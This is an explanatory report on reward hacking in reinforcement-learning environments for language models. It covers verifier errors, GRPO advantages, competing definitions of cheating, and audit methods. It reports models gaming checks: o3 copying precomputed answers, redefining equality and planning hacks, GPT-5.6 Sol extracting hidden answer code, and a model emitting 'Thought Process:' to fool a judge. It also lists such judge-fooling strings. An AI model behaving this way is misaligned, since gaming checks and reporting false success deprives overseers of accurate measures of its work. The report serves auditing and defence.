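# Reward hacking in reinforcement-learning environments: how verifiers come to reward wrong or empty answers, and how audits find it

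## How a reinforcement-learning environment grades a model

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, the attempt receives a numerical score called a reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-reward attempts more likely. For large language models, the tasks now come in environments. An environment consists of a set of tasks, the tools the model may use (such as a code interpreter or a simulated website), and a verifier, which is the program, test suite or second model that computes the reward from the model's work.

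Reward hacking is, roughly, earning that reward without doing what the designer wanted. It happens whenever the verifier accepts a wrong or empty answer that the model sometimes produces, even if the model isn't trying to cheat. Auditing an environment means finding such answers, preferably before training teaches the model to give them regularly.

*Tulu 3* (Lambert et al., 2024), a published recipe for training open language models, gave this kind of training its current name, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The usual practice had been to score completions with a reward model, a neural network that learns to imitate human preferences. *Tulu 3* replaced the reward model with a function that returns 10 if the answer is verifiably correct and 0 otherwise, and used it to train on roughly 30,000 prompts, which included school word problems, competition mathematics, and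 instructions with constraints that a program can test.

### One task, from prompt to score

Prime Intellect hosts a public hub of reinforcement-learning environments, and its documentation page *Environments* opens with a very simple one. The first task has a prompt, "What is 2+2?", and a stored reference solution, "4". The software sends the prompt to the model. The model's reply is called the completion, and the full attempt is called a rollout. Here the rollout is a single reply, but a model with tools can go through many rounds of calls and results before it stops or reaches a turn limit.

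The verifier in this example is one line of code. It returns 1.0 if the string "4" occurs anywhere in the model's last message and 0.0 otherwise. "The answer is 4" therefore earns full reward, but so do "14" and "certainly not 4". This is a teaching example, not a production verifier, but it shows how easily a sensible-looking rule can reward wrong answers.

The usual remedy is to extract the answer first and then compare it with the label. For the school word problems, Lambert and colleagues extracted the final number in the completion. If the label is 4, this rule correctly rejects "14", but it also wrongly rejects "It is 4, and I confirmed this in 2 ways", because the final number is 2. Their competition problems were harder to grade because models often ignored the requested answer format, so the team looked for the answer in three different ways. Moving from one format to this flexible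 scheme sometimes raised reported evaluation scores by up to 10 points, without any improvement in the mathematics. The same extraction logic also decided the training rewards.

Some verifiers produce a graded score, and someone has to choose the acceptance threshold above which a completion counts as a success. One of Prime Intellect's examples computes the similarity between completion and reference on a scale from 0 to 1, then gives a reward of 1 for anything above 0.8 and 0 for everything else, so a completion at 0.81 gets the same reward as a perfect one. Other environments use no threshold and take a weighted sum of several scores, so a completion can get part of the reward for being short or tidy.

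### The main kinds of verifier

**Answer matchers** compare a model's final answer with a reference answer. The better ones convert both to a standard form or test them for symbolic equivalence, so that "1/2" and "0.5" count as equal.

**Unit tests** run the model's program and check its behaviour. In software-repair tasks, the verifier typically runs tests that failed before the repair and should now pass, along with tests that passed before and should still pass. Behaviour that the tests don't cover doesn't affect the reward.

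**Proof checkers** such as Lean, a language for writing formal mathematics, verify that each step of a proof follows. This is the strongest guarantee any of these verifiers gives, but it covers only the formal statement. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of verifier errors, points out that Lean does not certify that the statement encodes the intended problem, so a correct proof of a mistranslated theorem passes.

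**Model judges** are language models that receive the completion, usually with a reference, and return a verdict. Developers use them when a program can't grade the completion. A program still tends to convert the verdict into a reward. For example, Prime Intellect's sample judge gives a reward of 1 if the letters "yes" appear anywhere in the verdict.

**Rubrics** break a judgement into separate criteria, which a judge scores one by one, and they are common for medical answers and open-ended writing. (Prime Intellect uses "rubric" more loosely, for the object that holds all of an environment's scoring functions.)

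### False positives and false negatives

To call any of these verdicts an error, one needs something to compare it with. Let r\* be the intended reward, the one the designer would give after seeing everything relevant to the task, and let r be the reward the verifier actually emits. With both limited to 0 and 1, there are two error rates:

$$\text{false-positive rate} = P(r=1 \mid r^*=0), \qquad \text{false-negative rate} = P(r=0 \mid r^*=1)$$

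A verifier is sound if it accepts no wrong completion, so the first rate is zero. It is complete if it rejects no correct one, so the second rate is zero. For the 2+2 task, the rule that searches for "4" anywhere is complete as long as the model writes numerals, but it is very unsound. Taking the final number instead makes the verifier much sounder but somewhat less complete. Both rates depend on the completions used to measure them, so a rate means little without a stated set of completions.

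A verifier with a low false-positive rate can still give most of its rewards to wrong answers. In an invented example, a model makes 1,000 attempts at hard problems and gets 20 right. The verifier has a false-positive rate of 5% and a false-negative rate of 10%. It accepts 18 of the 20 correct completions and 49 of the 980 wrong ones, so almost three quarters of the rewards go to wrong answers. On easy problems, where most attempts are correct, the same verifier would give nearly all its rewards to correct answers.

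The designer chooses the intended reward. A right answer that rests on broken reasoning is a success if the designer cares only about final answers but, as Gupta and Joshi note, a false positive if the designer wants valid reasoning.

### From score to model update

A reward changes nothing until an algorithm turns it into an adjustment of the weights. A widely used algorithm for this is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced as a cheaper alternative to training a second network that predicts rewards. GRPO samples a group of G completions for the same prompt, scores them all, and gives each an advantage:

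$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here r_i is the reward of completion i, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. A positive advantage makes the completion more likely next time, and a negative one makes it less likely. In the basic version, every token (word or word fragment) of a completion gets the same advantage, so the update does not distinguish the part that earned the reward from the rest.

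In an invented group of eight completions, the verifier accepts one wrong answer and rejects the other seven. The rewards are one 1 and seven 0s, so their mean is 1/8, or 0.125. Their variance is 1/8 × 7/8, about 0.109, and their standard deviation is about 0.331. The accepted wrong answer gets (1 − 0.125)/0.331, which is about +2.65. Each of the others gets (0 − 0.125)/0.331, about −0.38.

Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, gives the general form. If p is the share of completions that the verifier accepts, each accepted completion gets an advantage of √((1−p)/p) and each rejected one gets −√(p/(1−p)). Neither expression includes the intended reward r\*, so if one of the seven rejected answers was correct, the update still makes it less likely, as it does the other six.

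The exact figures depend on the convention for computing the variance, as *OR Else* (2026) notes for group-relative advantages in general. Dividing by seven instead of eight gives +2.47 and −0.35. According to Gupta and Joshi, the Dr. GRPO variant leaves out the standard deviation altogether, which would make the advantages +0.875 and −0.125, still higher for the wrong answer.

Dividing by the standard deviation matters for audits because, as Lambert (2025) observes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, groups with nearly all answers right or nearly all wrong have a small standard deviation and so get larger advantages. A lone accepted completion gets +2.65 in a group of eight, about +3.87 in a group of 16 (the size used in *DeepSeek-R1* by Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), and about +7.94 in a group of 64 (the size used in *DeepSeekMath*). But GRPO averages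 over the group, so the group as a whole contributes less when its one success is rarer. An identity in *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) implies that the total upward weight is √(p(1−p)), which falls from 0.33 to 0.12 as the lone success goes from one in eight to one in 64.

Dividing by the standard deviation also erases the size of the reward. The first model in *DeepSeek-R1* received one reward for accuracy and an equally weighted one for putting its reasoning inside the required tags. Suppose each reward is 0 or 1, and in a group of 16 completions every answer is wrong and only one has its tags in order. That completion gets an advantage of +3.87, the same as a lone correct answer would get if all 16 were well formatted. Halving the format reward would not change this, because the standard deviation would halve too. The designers intended to reward the tags, but a small accidental reward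 can produce just as large an advantage if nothing else in the group differs.

If all the rewards in a group are equal, every numerator is zero, so every advantage is zero. (Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero.) The reward then contributes no gradient for that group, whether the verifier rejected eight honest attempts or accepted eight empty ones. GRPO's objective usually also includes a penalty for drifting from a reference model, which can still change the weights.

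Training needs tasks that the model sometimes passes and sometimes fails. Barber and Denain, who gathered views from 18 people at environment start-ups and AI laboratories for Epoch AI's newsletter in early 2026, report that several of them wanted a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. This is a sensible way to filter out tasks that are too hard, but it doesn't test whether the verifier accepts only correct answers. An impossible task would pass the filter if its verifier wrongly accepted one attempt in forty.

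Mroueh also proves, in an idealised setting, that repeated GRPO updates raise the probability of getting a reward of 1 above where it started. Gupta and Joshi conclude from this that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including false positives, although which errors a real model picks up depends on more than the algorithm.

### Where errors enter

Gupta and Joshi locate four points at which errors get into this loop, and the 2+2 task is enough to illustrate them.

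The first source of error is the reference answer. If the stored answer is wrongly given as "5", even a perfect verifier will reject every correct completion and reward a wrong one, so a single bad label produces both kinds of error. The second is extraction and configuration, where the final-number rule failed on "2 ways". These faults are easy to overlook because the comparison that follows may work perfectly.

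The third is the verifier itself, such as a string search that accepts "14", a test suite with no negative inputs, or a judge that approves of confident prose. The fourth is access, since an agent with a shell might be able to open the file that contains the reference or overwrite the program that computes the score. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees gave two examples of models looking up answers, one that searches for a published solution and one that inspects later versions of the code repository it is supposed to repair. In such cases, the reward doesn't show whether the model can do the task, even though the answer can be right and the comparison sound.

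### Why RLVR seemed hard to game

The case for RLVR was that it avoids a weakness of reward models. A reward model is a neural network that makes mistakes, and a model trained against it can drift towards bad completions that score well. *DeepSeek-R1* reports keeping neural reward models out of its reasoning tasks because its developers had seen them succumb to reward hacking in large-scale training. A check that matches an answer or runs a program has no learned preferences to exploit. Gupta and Joshi cite an earlier survey that went further and presented RLVR as effectively eliminating reward hacking, on the grounds that a model cannot trick a compiler or a proof checker.

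The contrast seems broadly right, but a compiler checks only whether code compiles, so somebody still has to write tests for what the code does. Problems also appeared early. When Lambert and colleagues loosened the penalty for drifting from the starting model, average scores across their evaluations typically fell, and they documented over-optimisation on the prompts with programmatic constraints. The falling average could partly be ordinary forgetting, but Mroueh cites the constraint result as reward hacking, while describing verifiable rewards as more resistant to it than learned ones.

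### Who makes and buys environments

Much of this scoring code now comes from outside the laboratories that train on it. Barber and Denain describe the suppliers as specialised start-ups, older data-labelling companies such as Mercor, Surge, Handshake and Turing, and software firms that help build environments around their own products. The buyers are frontier laboratories and newer model developers such as Cursor, which also build environments in-house. Interviewees mostly put the price of a task at $200 to $2,000, with contracts often running to six or seven figures a quarter, and an exclusive deal costs four to five times as much as a shared one. Barber and Denain compare these prices with Mechanize's estimate that computing costs about $2,400 per task during training, so buying a cheaper task is a poor saving if the task is broken. These figures come from people in the industry, and the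 market was changing quickly.

The same people said that robustness against reward hacking was the most important mark of quality. One said that "high reward must mean the task was actually solved, not hacked." A founder added that achieving this takes many rounds of revision.

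## What counts as a reward hack

People who build and buy environments want to reward solved tasks, not hacked ones, so they need to tell the two apart. Researchers have proposed several definitions, and the same rollout can be a hack under one and a success under another. The older definitions, from reinforcement-learning theory, compare the reward a designer wrote with the reward the designer wanted. The newer ones, from organisations that test finished models, are mostly about cheating.

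### Definitions that compare two rewards

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, described reward hacking as gaming an objective with solutions that satisfy it literally but miss the designer's intent. One of their examples is a cleaning robot that closes its eyes because it earns reward for not seeing any mess. The robot doesn't have to mean any harm. From an agent's point of view, they write, a bug that gives it an enormous reward is simply how the environment works. Their definition also covers tampering with the sensor or memory that holds the reward, which researchers often call wireheading.

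Whether a loophole is a fault also depends on the designer's purpose. Google DeepMind (2020) gives the example of a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the block over. This is a good result if the designer is testing whether an algorithm can maximise a given objective, but a failure if the designer wants stacked blocks.

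Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the idea a formal definition. They call the reward used in training the proxy. A policy is a rule for choosing actions (for a language model, its probabilities of producing each completion), and J(π) is the average reward that policy π earns. The proxy and the true reward are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

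$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

Moving from π to π′ would raise the proxy reward and lower the true reward. Hackability here is a property of the two reward functions, so it doesn't require a model to make that move or intend to.

Their example is a household robot with three rooms to clean, each worth 1 to the owner. Suppose the robot earns reward only for the attic. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 on both the proxy and the true reward, while cleaning only the other two rooms scores 0 on the proxy and 2 on the true reward, so the pair is hackable. If the robot earns reward for the attic and the bedroom, switching from one set of rooms to another can't raise the proxy while lowering the true reward. But it can if the robot may act at random. Cleaning only the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true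 reward, while cleaning only the attic half the time and nothing otherwise scores 0.5 on both, so switching from the first to the second raises the proxy and lowers the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. If every random policy is allowed, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. But for a finite set of policies, the corrected theorem in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) guarantees that a non-trivial unhackable proxy exists as long as the policies' visit counts (how often each takes each action in each state) don't all lie on one line. An auditor can't use the theorem to determine whether a particular verifier is such a proxy.

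Language models sample their completions at random, so nearly every imperfect verifier is hackable in this sense, including some that never accept a wrong answer. Suppose the verifier for the 2+2 task accepts only "4" and rejects even "four". A model that always writes "four" is always right but earns nothing. A model that writes "4" half the time and "5" half the time is right half the time and earns 0.5 on average. Moving from the first model to the second raises the reward and lowers correctness. The definition is useful for proving theorems, but it would put almost every task in an audit into the same category.

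Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a less strict definition in 2024, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. It starts with a reference policy, such as the model before training, and a proxy that correlates with the true reward under that policy. The proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it does worse on the true reward than the reference policy.

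Recent work on RLVR tends to use "reward hacking" for something that happens during training. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) defines it as a policy raising its trained reward while the true objective falls. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) produced this pattern in a small simulated problem, where the verifier's acceptance rate and the share of hacked responses rose together while correctness eventually declined.

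A fall in the true reward is strong evidence of hacking, but not all hacking causes one. Suppose a model can't solve any of 100 hard tasks, but learns during training to submit blank answers that the verifier accepts. Its reward rises from 0 to 100% while its correctness stays at zero, and an auditor would want to know about that.

### What evaluators call cheating

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) uses the term for any way in which a model cheats on a task. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, notes that this usage is loose because a model receives no reward for its score in an evaluation, but it takes the cheating as evidence of something the model learned in training. According to *Confusion around the term reward hacking*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the results don't fully support that inference. In a comment on the post, its author suggests that a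 correct reward might instead have taught the model persistence, which then generalised badly.

The post distinguishes misspecified-reward exploitation, in which training reinforces unwanted behaviour because the reward function scores it highly, from task gaming, in which a model cheats on a task it was given in a prompt. The first can happen without the second. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes a reward model at OpenAI that gave higher scores to outputs mentioning goblins and similar creatures, and the models trained on it learned to mention them. The reward was wrong, but it would be odd to call the models' behaviour cheating.

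For its more recent evaluations, METR (2026) defines cheating as improving performance by exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment or using strategies the task disallows, instead of solving the task within the expected constraints.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, defines cheating as a model exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the task works in practice, in a way that invalidates the measurement (Hamin and Edelman, *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*). According to a companion NIST page, whether a solution counts as cheating depends on the evaluator's intent, regardless of whether the prompt stated a rule against it or the model understood, or should have understood, that it was unwelcome.

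The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs cybersecurity tests in which models are supposed to hack, but only within a defined scope and set of rules. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that AISI counts an action as cheating if the model uses it as a shortcut to the goal and it is either outside the task's scope or explicitly banned. This definition depends much more than CAISI's does on what the task's authors wrote down.

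None of these definitions formally requires intent to cheat, but intent can still affect how people apply them. METR set aside one task from its 2025 findings because it couldn't tell whether models were breaking a stated restriction as a learned strategy or had just forgotten it. There was less doubt in the case of OpenAI's o3, which answered "no" all ten times METR asked whether one of its hacking plans followed the user's intention.

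That answer matters for deciding whether to trust o3, but less for auditing a training environment. If the verifier accepts a wrong answer, GRPO gives it the same advantage whether the model was cheating or confused. CAISI's approach therefore seems better suited to audits. It uses the designer's intent as the standard and treats the model's intent as a separate question.

### Faulty verifiers, hackable tasks and models that hack

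A report that an environment "has reward hacking" could be about the verifier, the task or the model.

Many of a faulty verifier's wrong verdicts create no opportunity to hack. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) reviewed 150 rollouts that five benchmarks had scored as failures and found that 15.3% of those verdicts were wrong. The verifier had rejected an acceptable result in 10.7% of the rollouts, and the task itself was broken in 4.7%. They reviewed only recorded failures, so they could not estimate how often the same verifiers accept bad work.

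A task is hackable if at least one wrong completion is known to get past its verifier. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) tested 1,860 tasks from benchmarks for agents that work in a computer terminal. Three frontier models were asked to hack the tasks without seeing the verifiers' source code. A model judge, with human auditing, identified hacks in 409 tasks, or 22%. On the widely used Terminal Bench 2.0, the figure was 47 out of 89. These numbers don't measure how often a model would hack without being asked, and a longer search might find more hackable tasks.

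The third possibility is that a model hacks during ordinary work. METR found this in 0.7% of o3's runs on one suite of tasks, but in every run on one task from another suite. METR suggests that hacking may have been more common on the second suite because the model could see the entire scoring function. A hacking rate therefore applies only to the model and tasks it was measured on.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) plants vulnerabilities in every task to isolate the model's contribution, which is whether it exploits them. Because the designer knows every planted hack in advance, software can flag its use without a judge having to interpret the rollout.

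### Classifying hacks by what the auditor observes

An auditor can usually see what a model submitted and what it did, but not why. The following classes rely only on observable facts.

| Class | Example | Why the verifier accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| No content | A blank or an unfilled template earns reward | Nothing checks that an answer is present |
| Wrong content accepted | "14" earns full reward when the answer is 4 | The comparison or test is too loose |
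| Proxy property satisfied | A model crashes a server instead of exploiting the specified vulnerability | The verifier measures something that usually accompanies success |
| Answer copied | A program finds and returns the result that the scoring code has already computed | The output is correct, but the model didn't do the work |
| Verifier altered | A program redefines equality so that every comparison succeeds | The model changed the code or data that produces the score |

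The crashed server comes from CAISI's evaluation logs, and the last two examples come from METR's tests of o3. Hamin and Edelman use only two categories. Their "solution contamination" corresponds to copied answers, and their "grader gaming" covers most of the rest. The finer division is useful because each class needs a different fix. For example, a stricter comparison would reject "14", but it would not stop a model that can rewrite the comparison.

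The boundaries between classes are not perfectly sharp. Every verifier measures a proxy, so one could describe "14" as satisfying the property of containing a "4". Skalse and colleagues treat tampering with the reward as a special case of reward hacking, and call the line between tampering and other kinds of gaming somewhat imprecise. A single completion can also fit two classes, for example if a program disables the tests and then returns nothing. The auditor can then classify the completion by the feature whose removal would make the verifier reject it. Here that feature is the disabled tests, so the hack belongs under "verifier altered".

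### Hard cases

**A program hard-coded to the visible tests.** Suppose the prompt includes five test cases, and the model writes a program that recognises those five inputs and returns stored outputs. If the designer wanted a general program, this one is wrong, though it satisfies the proxy of passing the visible tests. CAISI counts such test-specific logic as cheating. If hidden tests reject the program, the model has attempted a hack but hasn't shown that the task is hackable. A lookup table is legitimate, however, if the function has only five possible inputs.

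**A right answer from invalid reasoning** is a hack only if the designer also wanted valid reasoning, in which case it belongs under "wrong content accepted". A similar problem arises with agents that operate software. Dong and colleagues point out that an agent can violate a constraint on the way to a final state that looks correct, and a verifier that inspects only the final state will miss the violation.

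CAISI counts finding an answer online as cheating, even when the prompt did not forbid it, if the task was supposed to measure problem-solving. Its logs contain a small number of such cases. Under AISI's narrower definition, the verdict would depend on whether the search was outside the task's scope. For some tasks, looking things up is part of the skill, as Dong and colleagues say of work on the live web. Because the answer may be entirely correct, the auditor can't settle the case by examining it, and the task's designer has to say what it was supposed to demonstrate.

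**An impossible task.** One desktop task in the audit by Dong and colleagues required the computer's battery percentage, but the virtual machine had no battery data. Impossible tasks are useful for testing because any claim of success is wrong, so a verifier that accepts one has produced a false positive. NIST's page describes researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic who built impossible versions of common benchmarks, on which some leading models cheated in a majority of cases. The designer should decide in advance whether an honest report that the task can't be done earns any reward.

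METR found that in many runs of a programming task, the model assumed the environment contained the answers and wrote code to read them, but there were none. METR counted this as reward hacking because training might have instilled the habit, though it acknowledged that it isn't clear whether trying to read nonexistent answers is really cheating. In this report's terms, the behavior is evidence about the model and not about the task, since there was nothing to copy.

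**A correct answer that breaks an unstated rule.** CAISI's cybersecurity tasks were meant to have models cause a specified outcome on a server by exploiting a particular vulnerability. *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* acknowledges that the original prompt did not state this requirement. Some models crashed the server with a generic attack instead. CAISI still counts this as cheating because it spoils the measurement. Since the prompt omitted the rule, it would be harsh to treat the attack as strong evidence that a model is dishonest, and an audit should record the omission as a fault in the task.

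### How the definition changed a measurement

METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows how much can depend on these choices. METR tried to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. But METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways.

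| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Drop from the data | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | outside the range where METR considers its tasks reliable |

In an invented example, a model attempts one long task ten times. It succeeds honestly three times, fails honestly twice and cheats its way to a pass five times. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if the auditor drops those runs, and 80% if cheating counts as success. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate crosses 50%, so whether this task falls within it depends on how the auditor counts cheating.

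Dropping the disputed runs changes which tasks remain. In METR's case it left no data for several informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. If a model cheats mainly when it is stuck, dropping those runs also removes attempts that would otherwise have failed, which overstates the model's ability. Counting them as failures can understate it, because a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement of the model's capabilities.

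### What to write down before testing

Many of these disputes are easier to settle if the auditor records the task's intent before looking at any results. Four entries are enough for most tasks. For an invented task in which a model repairs a program that calculates invoices, they might read:

- **Intended result:** the program calculates the correct total for every valid invoice, including kinds that the visible tests don't cover.
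- **Permitted means:** reading and editing the program, running the visible tests, and installing packages from an approved list.
- **Forbidden means:** changing the tests or scoring code, looking up the published repair, and writing code that recognises particular test inputs.
- **Acceptance threshold:** all hidden tests pass, with no partial reward.

Rules about which means are allowed can easily be too loose or too strict. On one benchmark, CAISI hadn't told models that they couldn't look up solutions online. On another, it had told them not to look up "any additional information" about a vulnerability, even though it considered downloading the software's source code reasonable. Its new prompt allows the download and forbids looking up analyses of the vulnerability or code that exploits it. CAISI advises evaluators to state all the rules they intend to enforce, and no others. The clearer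 wording also reduced false alarms when CAISI reviewed its transcripts.

The permitted means should include the tools and network access that the environment provides. CAISI had been running a well-known coding benchmark with internet access while other evaluators ran it without. It discovered this by reading their transcripts, because the benchmark's documentation didn't clearly recommend either setup.

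A written rule still needs enforcement. In METR's 2025 results for one task, which MIRI reproduces, o3 planned a hack in 80% of runs with the original prompt and in 95% when the prompt asked it to use only methods the designer likely intended. METR ran each prompt 20 times, so the difference is three runs and doesn't show that the instruction increased hacking, but the instruction clearly didn't solve the problem.

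Auditors who set an acceptance threshold should also decide beforehand how to count rollouts that reach it by forbidden means. In its revised prompt, CAISI tells the model that crashing the server without exploiting the specified vulnerability counts as a failure. Auditors who decide only after the results are in will have to choose between numbers as far apart as METR's.

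## Testing a verifier with answers that contain no solution

Once the auditor has written down the intended result and the acceptance threshold, the easiest test is to submit completions that contain no solution and see whether any earn a reward. Unlike most tests of a verifier, this one doesn't require anyone to work out which completions are correct, because an empty string is a wrong answer to nearly every task. Tasks where the right thing to do is nothing are exceptions and need separate treatment.

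### Running the probes

Six probes make a reasonable starting set.

| Probe | A fault it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Empty string | The reference answer is missing too, and the comparison treats two missing answers as equal |
| A single punctuation mark | A model judge approves although there is nothing to judge |
| A generic opening phrase, such as "Let's solve this problem step by step." | A model judge mistakes the start of an answer for an answer |
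| A bare answer template | Credit for formatting is enough to reach the threshold |
| The prompt, repeated | A string search finds the reference answer in the question |
| An agent that does nothing | The required final state is the same as the starting state |

Submitting the prompt itself as the answer is a useful test of a verifier. For example, a multiple-choice question contains all its options, so a verifier that searches for the text of the correct option anywhere in the completion will always accept the repeated question.

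The auditor runs every probe on every task through the same code that will compute the training reward, including the answer extraction and the step that converts a judge's verdict into a number. Checking only the judge's verdicts would miss errors in these steps. For example, if Prime Intellect's sample judge correctly wrote "I can't say yes to an empty answer", the code would find "yes" in the verdict and give the empty answer full reward.

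The test produces a score for each probe on each task. The auditor lists every score at or above the acceptance threshold by task, because a few bad tasks may barely change an average. In a hypothetical environment of 1,000 tasks, six probes produce 6,000 scores. Thirty acceptances would be a rate of only 0.5%, but if all thirty came from the empty string, a model could get full reward on 30 tasks by submitting an empty answer.

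The reference solution should go through the same code, because a broken verifier that returned 0 for everything would otherwise get a perfect result on this test. Errors and timeouts need their own entry in the results, since a verifier that fails to grade a completion hasn't rejected it. If a judge samples its verdicts at random, each probe needs several attempts, because a judge that accepts an empty string one time in twenty will usually reject it on the first try.

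### When partial credit adds up to a pass

Some verifiers add up several scores, so a completion can pass without earning any points for correctness. For example, a verifier might give 0.2 for using the required format, 0.3 for reaching a minimum length and 0.5 for a correct answer, and accept any completion that scores at least 0.5. A completion that has the required format and length would then pass even if it contained no solution.

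| Completion | Format | Length | Correctness | Total | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty string | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Reject |
| Template padded with filler, no answer | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.5 | Accept |
| Correct answer, short and unformatted | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Accept |
| Correct answer, short but well formatted | 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | Accept |

The padded template passes even though it contains no answer. An auditor who tried only the empty string would have missed this. The template and the short correct answer have the same total, so no threshold can separate them, and raising the threshold to 0.6 would reject both. The designer has to change the formula, for example by giving no credit for format or length unless the answer is correct.

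Removing the threshold and using the total score as the reward would not help much, because GRPO rescales rewards within each group of attempts. If seven wrong attempts at a hard task get 0.2 each for their format and a padded template gets 0.5, the template receives as large an advantage as a single correct answer would. An audit of a verifier with graded rewards should therefore also record probes that score higher than a genuine but wrong attempt, even if their scores are low.

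Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, found that a scorer in their own benchmark rewarded a submission with no trade records. The task is to download the records through an unreliable interface, clean them and submit them with a summary and a log. The scorer awards 100 points under six headings. Correctness is worth 30, but the scorer checks it only by comparing the number of submitted rows with the number the model declared. Under another heading, it gives credit for logging a retry, whether or not the retry recovered any data. The submission with no records had a tidy summary and a well-kept log, and it scored 0.648 out of 1.

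Empty submissions also earned credit in real runs. When Llama-3.3-70B had to handle every step of one task itself, it scored zero against the true records in all five runs. Zhang and colleagues trace its zeros to empty submissions, but the original scorer still gave it an average of 0.523. GPT-4o sometimes submitted no rows, along with a log stating that it couldn't fetch the data. The log was honest about the failure, but the scorer's rules give such a submission much of the credit for a success.

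### Comparing constant answers with chance

The baseline acceptance rate should be zero for an empty string, but not for every answer that involves no work. On questions with four options, a model that always answers "B" will be right about a quarter of the time, and a perfect verifier will accept those answers.

In a hypothetical environment with 400 four-option questions and randomly assigned correct letters, answering "B" every time would be correct 100 times on average. The standard deviation is √(400 × 0.25 × 0.75), or about 8.7, so any count within about two standard deviations, from 83 to 117, would be unremarkable. An auditor who expected zero acceptances would wrongly report about 100 false positives.

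Suppose instead that the verifier accepts "B" on 180 questions, or 45%. Either the answer key favours B, or the verifier accepts "B" when another letter is correct. The auditor can distinguish these cases by submitting each of the four letters separately for every question. A sound verifier accepts exactly one letter per question, even if the key favours B. If it accepts two letters for the same question, there is a fault, which the auditor can find without knowing the right answer. The verifier should also reject any completion that lists all four options.

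*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) includes the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. One check is whether a verifier that searches a response for the answer would reject a list of every possible answer. Another is whether the answers are complex enough to prevent guessing.

Guessing can affect training even when the verifier judges every answer correctly. If a model guesses at random among four options, about 90% of groups of eight attempts (1 − 0.75⁸) will contain at least one rewarded guess. These rewards favour no particular letter when the correct answers are spread evenly across the options, but if one letter is correct more often than the others, they favour that letter, and the model can learn to choose it without reading the question.

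### The judge that accepted "Thought Process:"

Model judges fail in much stranger ways than answer matchers. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a failure they found when a training run collapsed. They were training Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 30,000 questions. A much larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, compared each completion with a reference answer and returned yes or no, for a reward of 1 or 0.

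During the run, the model's completions shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and the model drifted sharply from its starting point. Afterwards, the researchers gave it 5,000 questions from a separate set. It answered 94.26% of them with only "Thought Process:". Most of the other completions were variants of "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge accepted about 90% of these completions, so anyone looking only at the reward would have thought training had gone very well.

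Zhao and colleagues then tested ten such completions, which they call master keys, on various judges. Four contain no words: a blank space, a full stop, a comma and a colon. The other six are openings such as "Thought process:", "Solution" and the words for "solution" in Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. They tried all ten on about 18,000 questions from five benchmarks, three on mathematics and two on a wider range of subjects. The general-purpose judges had instructions to answer "no" if a solution was unclear, incomplete or ambiguous.

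| Judge | Average false-positive rate | Highest rate for one probe on one benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 76.9% | 92.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Omni-Judge | 14.3% | 54.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| General-Verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Multi-sub RM | 1.1% | 11.5% |

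Other researchers had trained Omni-Judge, General-Verifier and Multi-sub RM specifically to grade answers. All the judges date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are weak evidence about any particular judge in use now.

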